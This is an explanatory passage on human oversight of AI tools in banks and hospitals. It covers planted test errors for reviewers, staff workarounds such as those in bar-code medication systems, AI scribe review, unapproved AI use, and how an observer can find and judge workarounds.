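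Planted errors in office work may be easier to recognise than a crooked bomb image in airport screening. A fictitious loan applicant might have no history in the bank's other records, and an officer who checked would immediately know the application was planted. Colleagues can also warn each other. The best planted error is probably a copy of one the system really made, with the personal details changed. Such copies also help address the complaint that planted errors do not resemble real ones, though they cannot cover types of error the system has not made before. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when average scores approach 90%, and a bank could do the same with its planted applications.

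Staff can also draw the wrong lesson from feedback. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see threats only in tests may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that the item was not a test. Airports guard against this by requiring staff to search the bag. A bank would need a similar rule requiring someone to investigate every override that turns out not to be a test.

### When a test error escapes

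An error planted to test people reviewing AI output can do harm if it reaches a customer or patient, unlike the fictional bomb shown to airport screeners, which exists only on the screen. If a hospital lowered a real patient's triage level to test a nurse and the nurse missed the error, the patient would wait too long.

The safest approach is to plant only fictitious or old cases and have the software cancel the result whatever the reviewer decides. This works well at a bank, where a decision can wait an hour before taking effect, but poorly in emergency triage, where a nurse would look for a patient who does not exist. The hospital could instead test its nurses on past cases during a quiet hour, but they would know they were being tested.

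Somebody also has to keep track of the planted errors and control who can change them. *Follow-up Audit of Deployment of Explosives Detection Equipment* (1999), an American government report, found that the aviation regulator had not done this for its explosives detectors. The regulator had given too little guidance on running the programme and choosing its settings, and had no controls over the use of restricted passwords. A manager with the password to a similar system at a bank could make the tests easier just before an inspection. The bank should also keep planted cases out of its statistics and out of any data it uses to retrain the AI, or the AI may learn from the planted errors.

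### Monitoring as surveillance

A system that tests people secretly, times their decisions and stores the results for years is surveillance, whatever its purpose. The attention cameras in self-driving test cars raise the same objection. *Airport security contradictions* (Bassetti, 2018), based on two years of observation at an Italian airport, describes how a change involving threat image projection had unplanned side effects that could strengthen workers' resistance to it. A study of one airport cannot show how common this is, but it is a reason to agree on the rules with staff before the first test.

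With 40 planted errors, a reviewer who catches 60% on average would score below 50% about 7% of the time, so an employer that disciplined everyone below 50% would punish some good reviewers. It would be fairer to report results for the whole team and show individuals their own scores privately. Retraining should wait until a person has seen about 200 planted errors.

Penalties can also distort the measurement. A loan officer who loses a bonus for each planted error missed can easily protect themselves by overriding the AI more often. Their detection rate would rise, but they would also overrule more correct scores.

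## Finding the workarounds in hospital systems

Planted errors and override logs show how staff respond to a system's output, but staff also do a lot that the system never records. In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) found 15 ways staff at five American hospitals worked around a scanning system meant to prevent medication errors. Override logs helped reveal only three. Research on workarounds with AI tools is more scattered, and no study appears to show that finding workarounds reduces harm to patients.

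### Work as imagined and work as done

Anyone who designs a hospital system or writes its safety case has to make assumptions about how staff will use it. If the safety case relies on nurses seeing an alarm before they give a drug, it fails wherever they cannot see the alarm. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, the consultant Dominic Furniss uses two terms from human factors to describe the gap between such assumptions and practice. Work-as-imagined is the job as procedures describe it, and work-as-done is the job as people actually do it.

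Procedures usually assume that the patient is awake, the wristband is readable, the battery is charged and a doctor is available. When that isn't the case, nurses still have to give patients their medicines on time. If somebody finds a workaround, colleagues may copy it until it becomes the normal way to work. The designers may never hear about the problem, because the medicines keep reaching the patients.

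### The bar-code study

With a bar-code system, a nurse scans the medicine and the patient's wristband before giving a dose. If the medicine does not match the patient or the doctor's order, a computer raises an alarm. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alarm and record a reason. Like many AI tools, the system issues warnings that somebody has to notice and can override, although it is not AI itself.

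Koppel and colleagues combined five methods between 2003 and 2006:

| Method | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Observation | Made 62 structured observations and shadowed 31 nurses |
| Interviews | Spoke to 29 nurses, as well as pharmacists, managers and IT staff |
| Meetings | Took part in hospital meetings about the system and medication safety |
| Failure analysis | Worked with a hospital team that listed 202 ways the medication process could fail, 92 of them involving the bar-code system |
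| Override logs | Analysed a month of records covering 307,698 medication administrations |

Observation helped identify 13 of the 15 workarounds. The logs contributed little because many workarounds look like correct use. Some nurses kept copies of patients' bar codes on doorframes, on their belts or around their arms. When a nurse scans one of these copies, the log shows a correct scan even if the patient is in another room.

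Seven of the workarounds skipped a step, such as scanning the medicine. Another seven changed a step or added one, and in the last, staff recorded a medicine as taken before the patient had swallowed it. The researchers linked the workarounds to 31 probable causes, including equipment faults, staff shortages, sleeping patients and noisy wards. In some cases, a label reminding staff to scan the bar code covered the bar code. Skipping the medicine scan had 19 probable causes, so fixing any one of them would not have ended the practice.

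Staff overrode the system for 10.3% of medications and on 4.2% of the occasions when they gave a patient medicine. Both figures include cases in which a nurse could not scan anything or did not try, so neither is the share of alerts that staff overrode, which the study does not report.

The logged reasons were often uninformative. In 24,620 of the 31,772 medication overrides that the researchers could classify (77%), the nurse had recorded only that the bar code would not scan, which could mean a fault in the bar code, the scanner or something else. An observer can use a log like this to choose which ward to visit, but still has to go there to find out what is wrong.

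The system was also worth protecting, because over a later year, 23,828 alerts at four of the hospitals apparently led staff to switch to a different medicine or patient instead of overriding the alert.

### From a cart in the corridor to the wrong patient

One workaround resulted from problems with the computer carts. Some were too big for patients' rooms, and others had to stay plugged into a corridor socket. Batteries were a problem throughout the study. Staff who had seen them die kept them charging constantly, which made them fail sooner.

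Suppose a nurse scans a blood thinner at the cart, then carries the drug and the scanner into the wrong room and scans that patient's wristband. The computer shows a mismatch warning, but its screen is in the corridor, so she doesn't see it and gives the drug to the wrong patient. She may also miss an audible warning, because staff sometimes muted the alarms to let patients sleep, and scanners could beep for correct scans as well as wrong ones.

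The nurse has scanned the drug and the patient, and the computer has detected the error, but the safety check fails because the warning appears where she cannot see it. Koppel and colleagues found this workaround only by watching nurses work.

Ordering nurses to take the cart to the bedside would not help if the cart can't fit through the door. Koppel and colleagues argue that repeating rules or adding new ones may not reduce workarounds, and that following the procedure should almost always be easier than avoiding it. Here, that would mean a smaller cart or a warning on the scanner itself. One of the two systems in the study already used handheld devices with a display.

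### Following an alert against one's own judgement

With some clinical AI, following the procedure can endanger the patient. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was receiving an elderly woman with very low blood pressure when an AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to do it anyway, and he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

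The hospital would not comment on the case, but said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it. In practice, the alert had triggered a protocol, and a colleague had turned it into an order. A log that recorded only whether staff gave fluids after an alert would show Hart's refusal as a failure to comply.

Protocols can also take up time. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Staff had to check every one, which took them away from patients they already knew to be at high risk. Kaiser said it tests and monitors its tools rigorously. An observer on such a ward should look for nurses who record checks they have not made, since the requirement to check every alert gives them a reason to.

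These individual accounts cannot establish how often nurses face such pressure, but they show that an observer has to ask what happens to staff who disagree with an alert. National Nurses United, an American union, has called for protection for nurses who override AI recommendations, according to OR Manager (2025).

### Drafts that go out unchanged

Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. The doctor is supposed to review the draft before signing it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot by 31 doctors at UC Davis Health in California. Of 960 notes with editing data, the doctors left 14.9% unchanged. In a separate assessment of 356 drafts, 5.3% contained an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

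The doctors may have read the notes they did not edit. They had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so they could have read every note carefully and still left far more than 14.9% unchanged. The hospital would need to know whether the unedited notes contained errors, which the pilot did not report.

A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, provides better evidence that doctors miss errors in drafts. According to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. Epocrates reports that they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. All but one doctor sent at least one reply containing an error, according to Medical Economics.

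Doctors also adapt in ways that make the drafts better. In *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), 30 clinicians at another Californian health system described how they used an AI scribe. The tool could not detect a patient pointing to a sore arm, so many clinicians said the location aloud. One narrated each stage of a rectal examination, and another summed up the visit at the end.

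This is a sensible repair, but Guo and colleagues warn that more medical jargon could confuse patients. Talking to the tool also does not prevent every error. Clinicians said it had attributed a spouse's transplant to the patient, and had picked up a discussion of another patient's chemotherapy when a nurse came into the room. Some also had to copy and paste text from the draft into the right part of the record, which can introduce more mistakes.

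### Tools the hospital has not approved

Some staff use AI that their hospital did not provide. *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists* (Bagla, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) surveyed clinicians who treat inpatients at a large American teaching hospital. Of the 54 who replied, 36 used AI in their clinical work without the hospital's endorsement. Most of them used OpenEvidence, a tool for medical professionals that draws on published research, and only four used ChatGPT. They mainly asked for possible diagnoses, treatment options and information such as a drug's possible side effects.

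Wolters Kluwer (2026) surveyed more than 500 American healthcare workers, half of them administrators, about unauthorised AI. It found that 17% had used it at work and 40% had come across it. Among the care providers who had used it, 45% said their main reason was to work faster. The survey does not show that the respondents' hospitals had forbidden these tools. Wolters Kluwer sells approved tools of this kind, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but workers may also under-report using something their employer forbids.

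Unapproved tools weaken all three oversight functions. Nobody can plant errors in a tool the hospital doesn't know about, and its output leaves no trace in the override log. If the duty manager suspends the approved tool, staff may ask a chatbot on their phones instead. A ban could make unapproved use harder to discover. It would be better for the observer to find out what staff use the tool for, so that the hospital can assess it or offer a safe alternative.

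### A practice the nurses kept quiet

Staff may hide a workaround even when they think it protects patients. Furniss recalls a research project on how AI and automation might fit into intensive care. Nurses there sometimes gave a drug without a prescription, against hospital rules, when a patient needed it urgently and no doctor was available. They saw less risk if the nurse was experienced, the drug was not very potent or the patient was already receiving it.

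The researchers considered a system in which a nurse would record the unprescribed dose and a doctor would immediately get a request to review it. The nurses said this was impossible. They did not want managers to know about the practice, because managers would "double down and exclude it". An AI prescribing system based on the official rules might then have blocked the drug, and nurses would have had to delay treatment or find another workaround.

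This is one consultant's account of a project on technology the hospital had not yet installed, but it shows why keeping names confidential may not be enough. The nurses feared losing the practice, and a report that named nobody could still have led managers to ban it. Before the observer starts, managers should therefore agree not to forbid a workaround until they have discussed with staff what it is for and how else to meet that need. They would need an exception for practices that put patients in immediate danger.

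The observer should keep names out of the notes, combine findings from several wards and have no part in staff appraisals. On a unit with three nurses on at night, even a description of the drug could identify someone. The observer also cannot promise complete confidentiality, since the law or professional rules may require them to report a serious danger. Staff should know about these limits before they say anything.

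*AI Safety in Health Systems*, a white paper by Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), recommends that lawmakers consider liability protection for health systems that share information about AI safety, but this would not protect a nurse from her own employer. The paper also recommends removing access to a tool after serious misuse. That is reasonable, but staff will say little about their workarounds if they think these count as misuse. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a 2013 review, mentions a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what an error was.

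### What a workflow observer would do

The observer should first read the official procedure and note which steps the tool's safety depends on. They then watch whole shifts, including nights and weekends, when fewer doctors are around. If a nurse departs from the procedure, the observer waits until the patient is settled and then asks why.

The nurses in Koppel's study knew researchers were watching them, which probably made them follow the rules more closely. A Dutch study, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, instead used disguised observation. This may be more accurate, but a permanent observer who hid the purpose of their visits would soon lose the staff's trust.

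Next, the observer compares the logs with what they saw. Scans of patients in different rooms a few seconds apart suggest that somebody is using copied bar codes. Low use of a tool is harder to interpret. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare workers in New York used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them, but the AI drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that staff never answered. In Kenya, *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* combined logs with interviews and found that some clinicians bypassed an AI adviser because they felt confident without it, a reason the logs alone would not have shown.

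The observer then has to decide whether each workaround is harmful or a sensible repair. It helps to ask which safety check the workaround removes, whether another check still covers the risk, and whether anyone else bears the cost:

| Workaround | Probable judgement | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning a copy of a patient's bar code | Harmful, because nothing electronic confirms who is in the bed | Replace damaged wristbands and remove the copies |
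| Describing findings aloud for an AI scribe | Sensible if the patient can follow | Teach clinicians to use plain language |
| Entering a higher pain score than the patient gave | Harmful even if the patient is urgent, because it falsifies the record and hides the tool's error | Make an honest override just as quick, and check how the tool rates similar patients |
| Giving an urgent, low-risk drug without a prescription | Possibly sensible when no doctor is available | Set limits, record the dose and have a doctor review it at once |
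| Asking an unapproved AI about a drug | Depends on whether staff check the answer and enter patient data | Assess the tool or provide an approved one |

The observer should not make these judgements alone. A pharmacist may know that a drug the nurses consider harmless is dangerous for some patients.

Somebody must then be able to act on the findings. In a white paper, Joyce and colleagues describe an arrangement at Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, that could be used for this. Each AI tool there has a named clinical owner and a named technical owner, who must put fixes into practice. Staff can mark an ordinary safety report as involving AI, and a central register collects other concerns, including tools that do not fit the way people work. The white paper reports no results from this arrangement. The register also depends on people submitting concerns, and staff may see no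 reason to report a workaround that gets the job done.

If a workaround disables an essential check and the owner cannot fix the cause quickly, the observer should tell the duty manager the same day. Suspending the tool is not always the safest response. For example, switching off bar-code scanning because some nurses scan copied wristbands would also remove the alerts that stop other nurses from giving the wrong drug. The manager could instead require a second nurse to confirm the patient's identity until the hospital replaces the damaged wristbands.

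### Whether mapping workarounds reduces harm

Koppel and colleagues did not measure medication errors or harm to patients. They report that changes to the equipment and hospital policies reduced several workarounds, but they give no figures.

The evidence that workarounds contribute to errors is better. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Medication Errors Occurring with the Use of Bar-Code Administration Technology* (2008) reviewed reports from organisations with bar-code systems and traced some errors to workarounds or overridden alerts. Such reports cannot show how often workarounds lead to errors, or whether finding the workarounds sooner would have helped.

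Workarounds also remained common after researchers had described them. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021) summarises a Norwegian study in which 44 nurses gave 884 medicines and departed from policy in more than half of the observations. The study suggests that publishing a list of workarounds does little unless each hospital fixes its own carts, labels and wristbands. It does not show that mapping workarounds fails, because the hospital may not have mapped and repaired its own.

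A trial of mapping workarounds should count medication errors, using observers who do not know which wards were mapped. Counting workarounds instead could be misleading. If managers ban them, the count may fall only because nurses have become better at hiding them.
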